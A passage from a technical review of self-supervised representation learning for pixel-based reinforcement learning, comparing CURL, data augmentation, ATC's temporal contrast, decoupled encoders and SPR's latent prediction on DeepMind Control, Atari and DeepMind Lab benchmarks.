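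The contrastive loss helps an agent even when its RL loss uses only unaugmented images. Srinivas and colleagues cropped images for the contrastive loss but gave SAC the originals, and scores after 500,000 steps averaged twice those of plain SAC from pixels. Laskin and colleagues report a fourfold improvement from augmentation alone. The two tests used different settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, the contrastive loss and augmentation seem to fix much of the same weakness, and augmentation fixes more of it with less computation.

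### The reply from CURL's authors

Srinivas and colleagues answered the objection in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They accepted that RAD and DrQ will probably work better when rewards are plentiful, because those agents optimise reward directly, while an additional loss can only pull the encoder towards some other goal. They argued that CURL is the better choice when rewards are scarce or when one encoder is needed for many tasks, because its contrastive loss does not depend on reward. As evidence, they cited a test in which they trained the image layers with the contrastive loss alone and still got good policies on most tasks.

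The argument about scarce reward is sound in principle. Without any reward, augmentation cannot create a TD error to train the encoder, but the contrastive loss would still train the encoder.

The benchmark scores offer little support for this reply, however. Ball-in-cup catch gives a reward only while the ball is in the cup, and RAD still scored 840 after 100,000 steps, compared with CURL's 769. A random policy sometimes catches the ball, so a task with much rarer rewards could give a different result. The reply also changes the standard for judging CURL, because an encoder that is useful for many tasks can be worth having even if it gives no advantage on the first one. But Srinivas and colleagues left studying such reuse to future work.

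### Nineteen losses with the same augmentation

A fair test of an auxiliary loss must change only the loss and keep the augmentation and the RL algorithm the same. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* by adding 19 different self-supervised losses to SAC, one at a time. The targets for these losses come from the agent's own experience rather than human labels.

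The losses fall into four classes. Six match two crops of the same frame stack: CURL's loss, two variants that also use the output of the actor or critic, and three losses (BYOL, DINO and SimSiam) that bring the features of two crops together without comparing them with other images. Two train the encoder to recognise a change to the input, such as a rotation or a swap of two consecutive observations. Two use reconstruction, either of the whole image or of small blacked-out patches. The other nine predict some parts of a transition, such as the action, the reward or the next features, from the remaining parts.

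Li and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 simulator steps on the six usual DeepMind Control tasks, with ten runs per task. To combine the tasks, they measured how far each agent was from the average agent:

$$S_A=\sum_{e}\frac{x_{A,e}-m_e}{s_e}.$$

Here *x* is the mean of the middle half of agent *A*'s runs on task *e*, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of *x* over all the agents tested. An agent one standard deviation above average on every task would have a relative score of 6.

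| Agent | Added loss | Augmentation | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None | Random shift | 6.03 |
| RAD | None | Random translation (crop on walker-walk) | 5.31 |
| SAC with DINO | Match two crops, no other images | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 3.96 |
| DrQ with crops | None | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 3.90 |
| SAC with reward prediction | Predict reward from features and action | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 3.83 |
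| CURL | Match two crops against other images | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 1.13 |
| SAC with crops | None | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 0.99 |
| SAC+AE | Reconstruct the image | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | 0.57 |
| SAC | None | None | −8.87 |
| SAC with SimSiam | Match two crops, no other images | Crop from 100 to 84 pixels | −12.54 |

No single loss made SAC perform as well as RAD or DrQ. But those two agents used different augmentations, so the direct control is SAC with the same crops and no added loss. Eleven of the 19 losses did no better than this control, and some made SAC considerably worse. With SimSiam, SAC performed worse than it had without any augmentation. Simple latent prediction, which predicts the next features from the current features and the action, scored −6.20, cancelling most of the benefit of cropping.

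CURL was barely ahead of the control, doing better on three tasks and worse on the other three. Its largest lead was on ball-in-cup catch, at 730 to 541, but the control's runs there had a standard deviation of 306. Reconstruction scored slightly below the control, so SAC+AE's large advantage over unaugmented SAC disappeared once both agents learned from cropped images.

DINO provides the strongest evidence for adding an auxiliary loss. It beat the control, which had no auxiliary loss, on five of the six tasks, scoring 917 to 541 on ball-in-cup catch and 923 to 725 on finger-spin. Some caution is needed because the best of 19 losses will look good partly by luck. On a harder version of the reaching task, the control scored 262, ahead of the rotation-recognition loss at 210, DINO at 200 and CURL at 116.

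Ten of the 19 losses are reward-free, depending only on observations and actions. Seven others use the reward as an input or a target, and the two variants of CURL use the outputs of networks trained with reward. Of the ten reward-free losses, only DINO, CURL and a loss that identifies the action taken between two images (which scored 2.30) beat the control. Three of the four losses that include reward as a target also beat it. Auxiliary losses in general therefore did somewhat better in this experiment than reward-free ones.

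The choice of augmentation mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. When Li and colleagues cropped from 88 pixels instead of 100, so that the picture moved less, the cheetah-run score of SAC with no added loss rose from 172 to 355. None of the 19 losses raised the score that high with the stronger crop. But the weaker crop reduced the score on reacher-easy from 654 to 348 and on walker-walk from 422 to 192. An auxiliary loss can easily appear to help if its agent uses a better crop for the task than the baseline does.

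### Searching for a better combination

A defender of auxiliary losses could object that Li and colleagues did not tune each loss. In a separate test on cheetah-run, lowering the added loss's learning rate could improve the score, so the standard settings may have put some losses at a disadvantage. Combining several losses might also work better than using one.

Li and colleagues addressed both points with an automated search over the weights of six losses and the crop strengths for the agent's encoder and the momentum encoder. The program trained agents with each candidate combination, then moved the candidates towards the best settings found so far. The first search, on cheetah-run, used 50 candidates and ran each one five times in each of 15 rounds, for about 3,750 training runs in total.

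The resulting combination had a relative score of 4.57 over the six tasks, higher than any single loss. A longer search on cheetah-run raised this to 4.90, and a third search, which used all six tasks at once, reached 5.50. This last score is slightly above RAD's 5.31 but below DrQ's 6.03, even though Li and colleagues had tuned the combination on the same tasks they used for the comparison. It beat DrQ on walker-walk (697 to 524), but DrQ did better on the other five tasks, including cheetah-run (360 to 314) and reacher-easy (714 to 625).

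All three searches gave the largest weight to a loss with reward among its targets, so the winning combinations were not reward-free either. The first search reduced the weight of CURL's loss to zero.

### Atari games and a real robot

The pattern was different on Atari. Li and colleagues trained agents based on Efficient Rainbow on seven games, with 20 runs per game and 100,000 agent steps per run. In agents with an added loss, the RL loss used the original images and only the added loss used augmented ones. Efficient Rainbow with no added loss had a relative score of 2.07. Using augmented images in its RL loss lowered the score to −2.22, and CURL scored −0.52. Only the autoencoder, at 4.82, scored higher than the unmodified agent.

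The autoencoder's lead comes mostly from two games. It scored 1,155 to Efficient Rainbow's 853 in Kangaroo, and 1,273 to 873 in Frostbite, but in both games the standard deviation between runs was larger than the difference. It was slightly behind in two other games and almost level in the remaining three. This is a reason not to dismiss reconstruction on Atari, but weak evidence that it works better in general.

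The effect of augmentation also varied by game. It raised the score in Demon Attack from 519 to 870 but cut it in Battle Zone from 14,840 to 4,770. These results do not directly contradict the Atari gains reported by Kostrikov and colleagues, because Li and colleagues used CURL's augmentation instead of DrQ's.

They also tested a real robot arm, which had to move its tip close to a cube as quickly as possible using images from two cameras. After each episode the arm picked up the cube and dropped it somewhere new, so training could continue without human help. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps, SAC without augmentation learned no effective policy. SAC with plain crops did best, ahead of CURL, the combination from the first search, and DrQ. The experiment covers only one simple task, but it is evidence that augmentation also matters outside simulation. It also shows that DrQ's lead over plain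 crops does not hold in every setting.

### The same losses as pretraining

An auxiliary loss might interfere with RL when both train the encoder at once. To avoid this, Li and colleagues also used some of the losses for pretraining. They trained an encoder on 100,000 steps of recorded experience, then fine-tuned it during 100,000 steps of RL with cropped images and no added loss. Because the pretrained agents had seen twice as much data, they also ran the ordinary agents for 200,000 steps. The table gives the scores on cartpole-swingup, where the recordings came from an agent learning the same task.

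| Added loss | Alongside RL, 100k steps | Pretraining on 100k, then RL for 100k | Alongside RL, 200k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 389 | 759 | 467 |
| CURL | 472 | 705 | 776 |
| DINO | 686 | 759 | 858 |
| None | 563 | Not applicable | 851 |

With equal total data, CURL and DINO did better alongside RL than as pretraining, and SAC with crops alone did better than any of the pretrained agents. Reconstruction was the one loss that worked much better as pretraining. Pretraining looks very effective if only the RL steps are counted. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern across the six tasks and attributed the advantage of pretraining on DeepMind Control to the extra data. That advantage is still useful to someone who already has suitable recordings.

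Pretraining could also lower scores. On walker-walk, the reconstruction agent scored 403 when both losses trained the encoder together, 308 after pretraining on a learning agent's experience, and 108 after pretraining on random behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that an encoder learns little about walking from images of a walker acting randomly.

### Later comparisons

Cagatan and Akgun's 2023 agent, BarlowRL, gives auxiliary losses a better result on Atari. It keeps CURL's random crops, momentum encoder and Efficient Rainbow base, but replaces InfoNCE with the Barlow Twins loss:

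$$L_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2.$$

*C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, over the batch, between feature *i* of one crop and feature *j* of the other. The first term pushes each feature to agree between the two crops. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes different features to carry different information, which prevents collapse without comparing one image with another.

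BarlowRL had a median human-normalized score of 29.6% over the 26 games of Atari 100k, compared with 21.1% for DrQ, 18.9% for Efficient Rainbow and 9.2% for CURL. Cagatan and Akgun suggest that CURL suffers from its small batches, since each query has only 31 wrong keys to distinguish from the right one in a batch of 32. If so, CURL's failure on Atari is stronger evidence against InfoNCE under those conditions than against auxiliary losses in general. In Road Runner, however, BarlowRL scored 2,955, compared with 11,843 for Efficient Rainbow. The comparison also combines 50 new runs of BarlowRL with scores other teams had published for the other methods.

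For continuous control, V-Simba's 2026 results still favour a strong agent without an auxiliary loss. But its network also differs from those of the agents it was compared with, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss the way Li and colleagues' experiment did.

CURL and BarlowRL both compare two views of the same moment, so neither loss directly trains the encoder to represent what happens next. SPR, which predicts the features of future frames, has the highest median in Cagatan and Akgun's table, at 39.6%.

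## Encoders trained only by contrast over time

A contrastive loss that helps as an auxiliary loss might also train an encoder by itself. In defending CURL, Srinivas and colleagues cited a test in which they stopped the critic's gradient just before the image layers, while the layers above still learned from reward. The agent learned near-optimal policies on most of the DeepMind Control tasks tested, but it did much worse than ordinary CURL on cheetah-run.

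The test doesn't show whether such an encoder can replace one trained by reward, because Srinivas and colleagues compared it with ordinary CURL, whose image layers learn from both losses, and not with SAC trained on the same crops. The reason for the failure on cheetah-run is also unclear. In another test, they trained a network to predict the body's true positions and velocities from three frames. It made larger errors on cheetah-run than on tasks where CURL learned as efficiently as SAC trained on the true state, so the cheetah's motion may be hard to infer from images. But the errors were also larger on walker-walk, where the detached encoder did not fail.

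Laskin and Abbeel, who co-wrote CURL, then worked with Stooke and Lee on Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), a loss designed to train the encoder alone. ATC, first posted in September 2020, matches each observation with a slightly later one instead of with another crop of the same observation.

### How ATC trains the encoder

The later observation comes from the same episode, *k* steps after the first. Stooke and colleagues set *k* to 1 on DeepMind Control and to 3 on Atari and DeepMind Lab. Three agent steps on Atari cover 12 screen frames, or about a fifth of a second. Each update has six steps:

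1. The program draws a batch of observations from a store of recent experience, along with the observation *k* steps after each one, and randomly shifts the images.
2. The encoder turns each earlier observation into a latent image, a coarse grid of numbers. On DeepMind Control the grid is 7 by 7 with 32 numbers at each position, or 1,568 in total.
3. A linear compressor reduces the latent image to a code of 128 numbers on DeepMind Control and 256 on the other two benchmarks.
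4. A small network called the residual predictor adds a correction to the code, which moves it forward by *k* steps.
5. Momentum copies of the encoder and compressor turn the later observation into a target code. No gradient passes through them.
6. The loss scores each predicted code against every target code in the batch.

With *f* for the encoder, *G* for the compressor and *m* for the predictor, the codes are

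$$c_t=G\,f_\xi(\text{aug}(o_t)),\qquad p_t=c_t+m(c_t),\qquad \bar c_{t+k}=\bar G\,f_{\bar\xi}(\text{aug}(o_{t+k})).$$

The bars mark the momentum copies, which use a τ of 0.01. The loss is InfoNCE, as in CURL, with the predicted codes as queries and the target codes as keys. A feature lowers the loss if it helps distinguish one observation from the others and either stays the same for *k* steps or changes predictably over them.

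In online RL, the program cycles through three steps. First, the agent acts in the environment, choosing actions based on the encoder's current output, and adds its observations to the store. The RL algorithm then updates the policy and the critic, if there is one, but its gradient does not update the encoder. Finally, ATC updates the encoder, compressor, predictor and InfoNCE's matrix *W*. Of these four, the agent uses only the encoder.

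"Encoder" here refers only to the image layers, which is narrower than its meaning for most of the agents described so far. On DeepMind Control, the RL loss trains another layer that reduces the 1,568 numbers of the latent image to 50 features. Reward therefore cannot change what the image layers extract, but it still determines how the agent combines their outputs and which ones it discards. This is an easier test for a reward-free loss than producing the final 50 features.

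### Contrast over time compared with contrast at one moment

The best direct evidence for using a later observation comes from *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (2020), which introduces PI-SAC, a version of SAC with an auxiliary contrastive loss. A network receives three frames and the next three actions, and has to pick out the true next three frames and rewards from a batch. The comparison agent instead had to recognise a shifted copy of the frames it had already seen, much as in CURL. PI-SAC did at least as well on all nine DeepMind Control tasks, whether or not the agents also predicted rewards.

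Unlike ATC, PI-SAC gives its predictor the actions. Without them, a network can learn only what usually follows an observation in the stored data, which came from older versions of the policy. Removing the actions made PI-SAC worse on most tasks. But Stooke and colleagues saw no strong improvement in preliminary attempts to give ATC's predictor the actions or train it to identify them. This may be because ATC predicts only one step ahead on DeepMind Control, where a single action changes the image little. The attempts were also brief, so they are weak evidence that actions don't matter.

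### Online results

Stooke and colleagues compared an encoder trained only by ATC with an end-to-end encoder on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | RL algorithm | Tasks | Runs per task | ATC-only encoder compared with end-to-end RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | SAC with random shifts | Six tasks | 10 | Equal or better on all six |
| DeepMind Lab | PPO with a recurrent network | Maze navigation and laser tag, each in a small and a large version | 5 | Equal or better after adjustments |
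| Atari | PPO | Eight games | 8 | Equal in five games, worse in three |

On DeepMind Control, the end-to-end agent also used random shifts. This is the right baseline because CURL had not shown a clear advantage over agents that used augmentation without an added loss. The ATC encoder, trained without any gradient from reward, matched the end-to-end agent's performance.

The clearest gain was on a version of cartpole-swingup that gives a reward only once the pole is upright, which the ATC agent mastered significantly faster. This result supports CURL's argument about scarce rewards, for which its own benchmark scores had provided little evidence.

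Cheetah-run again needed special treatment, with two encoder updates for every RL update instead of ATC's usual one. Stooke and colleagues also used more compact image layers to save computation, which slightly lowered scores on this task. ATC still roughly matched end-to-end RL, so the poor score of CURL's detached encoder did not reflect a general limit on reward-free training. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from contrast over time and how much from the extra updates.

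In the maze levels of DeepMind Lab, the agent has to find a goal object repeatedly, and the layout changes every episode. The object rarely comes into view early in training. With ordinary sampling, the ATC agent did slightly worse than end-to-end RL. It overtook end-to-end RL only after Stooke and colleagues trained ATC more often on frames that preceded a reward.

In laser tag, the agent often sees its opponents but rarely hits one by chance. ATC could learn to represent opponents before the agent had scored, and its agent improved while the end-to-end agent's average score stayed at zero. End-to-end RL probably fails only on the larger version of the task, since partly trained RL agents averaged 6 points on the smaller one. Doubling the number of ATC updates raised the score to the level of an agent whose encoder learned from both the ATC and RL losses. This adjustment was fairer than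 the one on cheetah-run because ATC's batches were half the size of the RL batches, so with twice the updates, both encoders trained on the same number of images.

On Atari, the detached encoder did clearly worse than end-to-end RL in Breakout and Space Invaders, but ATC helped as an auxiliary loss in these and other games. Using ATC only to initialize the encoder, with 10,000 updates on 100,000 steps of random play, also improved performance in several games, including Space Invaders. At least one of these two uses significantly improved performance in six of the eight games. Shelhamer and colleagues had found that initializing from a VAE mostly harmed Atari agents, so the choice of loss seems to matter for pretraining on random play.

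Stooke and colleagues also found it helpful to reduce the number of ATC updates as training on Atari went on. This could mean that the encoder soon had little left to learn, or that PPO learns better when its inputs stop changing. They suggested studying how changing features affect a policy's learning.

### How far the comparison excludes reward

The maze result is not strictly reward-free. To choose training frames, Stooke and colleagues gave each observation a sampling weight of

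$$w=1+\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^t|r_t|,$$

where the sum runs over the rewards that followed it. Reaching the goal is worth 10. With γ at 0.99, a frame seen 50 steps before the agent's only visit to the goal has a weight of 1 + 10 × 0.605, or about 7, compared with 1 for a frame from an episode without reward. The contrastive loss for each pair still ignores reward, but reward strongly affects how often each pair appears. The same kind of weighting would bias a critic's estimates unless the program corrected for it. An encoder needs no correction, because it does not have to estimate an average.

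Reward-based sampling is a legitimate way to build a better agent, and it requires no gradient from the RL loss. But in the maze, the strictly reward-free version performed slightly worse than end-to-end RL. An agent trained with ATC as an auxiliary loss, also without reward-based sampling, did slightly better than both. The RL gradient was therefore still useful in the maze, even with a good contrastive loss.

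Augmentation is another possible explanation for the gains in DeepMind Lab. ATC shifted its images at random, while the settings listed for the PPO agents include no random shift. Stooke and colleagues found that shifts improved ATC in DeepMind Lab, and they knew of no earlier use of them in three-dimensional environments. They did not report training an end-to-end agent on shifted images there. Augmentation probably doesn't explain their laser-tag result, because it cannot supply a reward that the agent has not yet found. It might matter in the maze, where the two agents performed similarly.

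ATC also had more settings to adjust than the end-to-end agent. Stooke and colleagues chose its update rate separately for cheetah-run and laser tag, its sampling rule for the maze, and its batches and augmentation for Atari. These choices are common, but each gave ATC another chance to do well. They report learning curves with one standard deviation shaded around the mean, so "equal" means the curves lie close together, not that a statistical test was done. Small differences in DeepMind Lab are uncertain because there were five runs per level.

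The networks were also small, with three or four image layers. A contrastive encoder might improve less on an end-to-end agent as strong as V-Simba. Still, the experiments show that reward was unnecessary for training the image layers of a good 2020 agent on DeepMind Control.

### Shortcuts in the contrastive loss

A contrastive encoder can fail to represent the ball in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. If a batch contains frames from many different moments, the paddle's position may be enough to match each frame with its partner, and representing the ball would then do little to reduce the training loss.

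PI-SAC had the same problem on reacher-easy, where an arm has to touch a target that stays still during an episode but moves between episodes. When *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* trained a decoder to generate future frames from the features, without letting it affect the encoder, the frames showed the target but not the arm. The target's position had been enough to tell the sequences in a batch apart. When the encoder was trained on randomly shifted images, its features captured both the target and the arm.

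Stooke and colleagues reduced the problem in Breakout by changing the batch. They usually drew observations individually, but for Atari they drew 32 sequences of 16 steps each. An encoder that identified only the sequence could do no better than chance among its 16 frames, for a loss of ln 16, or 2.77. If every frame came from a different episode, identifying the episode could bring the loss close to zero. Neighbouring frames are therefore hard negatives, wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Telling them apart probably depends on the ball, which keeps moving even when the paddle is still.

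This change helped significantly in Breakout but had no effect in the other Atari games Stooke and colleagues tested. On DeepMind Control and DeepMind Lab, individually drawn observations worked as well or better. In Breakout, a loss that only pulls matching pairs together, without using mismatched pairs, did not produce the same benefit.

They also mapped where the encoder responded most strongly in one Breakout scene. An encoder that did poorly in RL responded mainly to the paddle. Training with random shifts and short sequences moved the response close to the ball, where the encoder of a fully trained end-to-end agent also responded. An untrained encoder responded mostly to the bricks. In some other scenes, the end-to-end encoder also responded to the score display, while the ATC encoder responded only to important objects. These maps fit the explanation, but they come from selected examples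 and don't show what information an encoder's output contains.

Even with the improved loss, ATC did not match end-to-end RL in Breakout when it trained the encoder during play, but it did when Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder beforehand on demonstrations and froze it. So the loss can produce adequate features for the game if the data are good enough. The weaker result during play may come from the weak early policy, which rarely reaches later stages of the game, or from features that keep changing while the policy learns. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

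### Random shifts in ATC and in RL

Random shifts improved performance throughout DeepMind Lab, but on Atari they helped in some games and hurt in Gravitar. Shifting each image with a probability of 0.1 reduced the harm in Gravitar and kept some of the benefit in other games, so Stooke and colleagues used that setting for all the Atari games.

On DeepMind Control, the RL algorithm needed shifted images even when the encoder was frozen. The shifts couldn't have been improving the frozen layers, so they must also help the layers that the RL loss trains. This agrees with the earlier evidence that augmentation stabilises TD learning. It also means that RL still needs augmentation when it uses a reward-free encoder.

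Shifting full images means running every image through the encoder again, so Stooke and colleagues wanted to store the latent images and shift those instead. But three of the four image layers halve the resolution, so moving a latent image by one position corresponds to moving the original by 8 pixels, which is twice the usual maximum and was too large to work well.

They therefore introduced the subpixel random shift, which moves the latent image by a fraction of a position and computes each new value as a weighted average of its four nearest neighbours. A maximum shift of 0.5, equivalent to the usual 4 pixels in the original image, worked well. The agent scored as well as it did with shifted images, and RL updates no longer had to run the image layers.

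### Contrastive accuracy and RL scores

Across environments, Stooke and colleagues found no strong link between an encoder's final accuracy on the contrastive task and its RL performance relative to end-to-end training. In most of their offline tests, the encoder picked the right partner from hundreds of candidates more than 90% of the time. Random shifts often lowered this accuracy but improved the agent's score.

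They describe this as an anecdotal observation, but it is what we would expect from the shortcuts. An encoder that uses only the paddle in Breakout or the target in reacher-easy can have excellent accuracy and still leave out what the agent has to control. A researcher therefore has to run RL to choose between contrastive encoders, which makes training without reward less convenient.

### Earlier decoupled encoders

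Several earlier results show that it is too broad to call ATC the first method to match or beat end-to-end RL with a decoupled encoder. Stooke and colleagues made this claim when they presented ATC, and the technology news site Synced (2020) repeated it as a milestone.

Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, had already reported results as good as or better than those of end-to-end RL. They studied simulated robots that had to reach a target, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. They trained encoders on 20,000 images from a random policy, then trained PPO on the resulting 200 features.

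Their best method, SRL Splits, divides the features between losses. Two features are trained to identify the action taken between two images, which makes them encode the robot's position. This loss doesn't help locate the target, because the robot's actions don't move it. The other 198 features are trained to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The table gives the mean reward at the end of training. The maximum is 5 for the robot arm and 250 for the other tasks.

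| Task | End-to-end RL | Untrained encoder | Autoencoder | SRL Splits (includes reward prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot, target is a band | 215.7 | 211.9 | 188.8 | 205.1 |
| Mobile robot, target is a point | 231.5 | 208.0 | 192.6 | 232.1 |
| Robot arm | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Robot that can move in any direction | 185.2 | 201.5 | 230.3 | 237.8 |

SRL Splits was about level with end-to-end RL on the first two tasks and ahead on the other two. It also learned faster. On the second task, it reached 205.5 after a million steps, compared with 136.3 for end-to-end RL. Although SRL Splits decouples representation learning from RL, it is not reward-free, because it uses the reward to help train its encoder.

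Raffin and colleagues also tested versions without reward prediction. On the second task, reconstruction combined with action identification scored 185.4 after two million steps, about the same as end-to-end RL at 188.2. SRL Splits scored 219.5 after the same number of steps, so predicting the reward accounted for much of its lead. The plain autoencoder, which is fully reward-free, beat end-to-end RL on the last two tasks in the table.

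That autoencoder is technically a counterexample to the claim that ATC was first, but not a strong one, because an encoder with random, untrained weights also beat end-to-end RL on the same two tasks. Raffin and colleagues suggested that random features keep enough information when images are simple. The end-to-end agent must also have learned poorly for an untrained encoder to beat it, perhaps partly because end-to-end training was more sensitive to its settings in their experiments. Stooke and colleagues do not cite this work.

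SLAC is closer to ATC because its encoder keeps learning while the agent acts. *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019) explicitly separates representation learning from task learning. SLAC's model learns to reconstruct images and predict how its features will change. The model's loss has no separate term for reward, although Lee and colleagues describe past rewards as part of the observations it models. They reported better scores and sample efficiency than model-free agents, but this was before random shifts made SAC from pixels a strong baseline.

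PI-SAC also has a decoupled version, published two months before ATC. Its image layers receive no gradient from the actor or the critic. Over five runs per task, it was much more sample-efficient than Dreamer on six of nine DeepMind Control tasks, but it had difficulty with running and walking. On one balancing task with sparse rewards, all five agents with a decoupled actor earned perfect scores in every evaluation from 80,000 to 480,000 steps.

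Restoring the critic's gradient to the decoupled PI-SAC improved performance on cartpole-swingup and reacher-easy, made it substantially worse on three tasks, including cheetah-run, and changed it little on the other four. *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* therefore attributes the difficulty with running and walking to the decoupled version's inability to use the full set of future actions as an input. This is good evidence that a detached encoder can fail on cheetah-run for reasons other than the missing critic's gradient. But the loss also had future rewards among its targets, so the result does not show what a reward-free encoder could do.

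Stooke and colleagues describe both this work and CURL's test as showing worse performance than end-to-end RL, but the published comparisons were with jointly trained encoders and with Dreamer. Their claim is easier to defend in a narrower form, since ATC appears to have been the first single reward-free loss to train detached image layers that kept up with end-to-end RL, including a baseline with strong augmentation, across such varied benchmarks.

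### Decoupled encoders after ATC

Independent replications of ATC's online results are hard to find. The nearest outside test was less favourable, but it used a different contrastive loss and a frozen encoder. *Decoupling State Representation Methods from Reinforcement Learning in Car Racing* (Montoya, Daunhawer et al., 2021) trained encoders on 10,000 frames collected while an end-to-end PPO agent learned to drive. The contrastive loss matched patches within an image, consecutive images, and images with actions. Over six runs, agents using this encoder averaged 355 points, compared with 704 for a VAE and 895 for end-to-end RL.

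An untrained encoder averaged only 4 points, so training with either reward-free loss helped. Details mattered as much as the type of loss. The VAE scored about 150 until Montoya and colleagues gave it frames with the same spacing in time as the agent's own input, which raised the score to about 700. The contrastive loss also scored about 150 until they added the matching of images with actions, which raised the average to about 350. The contrastive results were very uneven, and two of the six runs did no better than an untrained encoder can. The experiment covers one game and tested neither ATC's momentum encoder nor its random shifts. Still, it shows that contrast over time does not automatically produce an encoder as good as an end-to-end one.

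Other researchers still train features separately from the policy, but often by prediction instead of contrast. OFENet, from *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), learns features by predicting the next observation while the agent trains. It expands the observation into a longer list of numbers, so it addresses a different problem from compressing images. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) builds on OFENet and notes that these features often improve SAC and PPO but make the networks considerably more complex.

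Recent agents for control also tend to train the encoder partly on reward. *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains its encoder to predict future features and rewards, then learns the policy and value function from those features, an arrangement similar to MR.Q's. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses contrast and latent prediction as auxiliary losses for agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience. In *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), the losses for predicting features, rewards and values all train the encoder, and only the policy's gradient does not reach it.

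## Latent prediction and world models

Latent prediction also trains an encoder on what happens next, but without comparing the correct outcome with incorrect ones. Echchahed and Castro class its losses as non-contrastive because they only make matching features more similar. The approach is also commonly called joint-embedding prediction.

Self-predictive representations (SPR) is the standard example in RL. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) added it to a modified version of Efficient Rainbow.

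### How SPR predicts future features

The program draws a frame stack from the replay buffer, together with the next five actions and the frame stacks that followed them. The encoder turns the first stack into a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position. A small transition model takes this grid and the first action and predicts the grid one step later. It then takes its own prediction and the second action to predict the next grid, and repeats this until it has used all five actions, without using any of the later frames.

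A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the real later frames. Further layers compress the predicted and real grids before the loss compares them. With *f* for the encoder, *T* for the transition model, *g* for the compression and *q* for a last linear layer on the prediction side, the calculation is

$$\hat z_t=f_\xi(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+k}=T(\hat z_{t+k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\qquad \hat y_{t+k}=q(g(\hat z_{t+k})),\qquad \bar y_{t+k}=\bar g(f_{\bar\xi}(o_{t+k})),$$

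$$L_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat y_{t+k}\cdot\bar y_{t+k}}{\lVert\hat y_{t+k}\rVert\,\lVert\bar y_{t+k}\rVert}.$$

The bars mark the target copies, which receive no gradient. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Five perfect predictions would give a loss of −5.

SPR's loss uses observations and actions but no rewards. But the encoder learns from the RL loss plus twice the SPR loss, so SPR is an RL agent with an auxiliary loss. The same prediction loss can train an encoder before RL starts, as in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

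### What the prediction loss adds

Schwarzer and colleagues compared SPR with the same Rainbow agent without the prediction loss, using identical settings and random seeds. The table gives human-normalized scores over the 26 games of Atari 100k.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, no augmentation | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| SPR, no augmentation | 30.7% | 46.3% |
| Rainbow, with augmentation | 34.6% | 48.0% |
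| SPR, with augmentation | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| SPR with augmentation, predicting one step | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| SPR with augmentation, no prediction over time | 27.1% | 50.7% |
| Rainbow with augmentation and a five-step contrastive loss | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Augmentation alone did slightly better than prediction alone, as it had in comparisons between CURL and RAD. But adding SPR's loss to an agent that already used augmentation raised its score, which CURL's loss had not clearly done.

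Most of the benefit came from predicting several steps ahead. With one step or none, the median was lower than with no added loss, although the mean was higher. This fits Li and colleagues' poor result with one-step latent prediction on DeepMind Control. None of the contrastive losses that Schwarzer and colleagues tried improved substantially on Rainbow with augmentation, even with the same five-step transition model.

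The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determines the median. Single games can also shift the mean. SPR's score in Up N Down was 247% of the human score, which alone added 9.5 percentage points to the mean. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) later listed SPR with a mean of 62% and a median of 40%, and a much lower score in Up N Down explains most of the drop in the mean. The prediction loss also lengthens a run, from 2.1 hours with Rainbow alone to 4.6 hours with SPR.

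SPR's loss trained the image layers, which hold about 80,000 of the agent's three to four million weights, and also the first layer of the value-estimating network, which the compression step reuses. When Schwarzer and colleagues skipped that step and applied the loss directly to the grid, the median fell to 17.1%. A reward-free loss may therefore help partly by training layers that an agent with a conventional encoder would train only with the RL loss.

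### Why a constant encoder solves the task

Latent prediction alone does not stop an encoder from giving the same features for every image. The predictor can then reach zero error by outputting that constant, but the features carry no information about the environment. Reconstruction rules this out because one constant cannot reproduce many different images, and a contrastive loss penalises it.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show the problem. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, use one in which the agent switches state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays where it is:

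$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose the encoder has one feature, which is 1 in state A and −1 in state B. From A, the average next value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the best linear predictor multiplies the current feature by −0.8. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 1.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.36. This error comes from the randomness of the transitions, so no predictor could remove it.

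The encoder can remove the error, though, by setting the feature to 1 in both states. It can also reduce the error by shrinking the feature. With values of 0.1 and −0.1, the error falls to 0.0036, a hundredth of what it was, although the predictor is no better at predicting which state comes next. Ordinary gradient descent on this loss therefore shrinks the feature towards zero.

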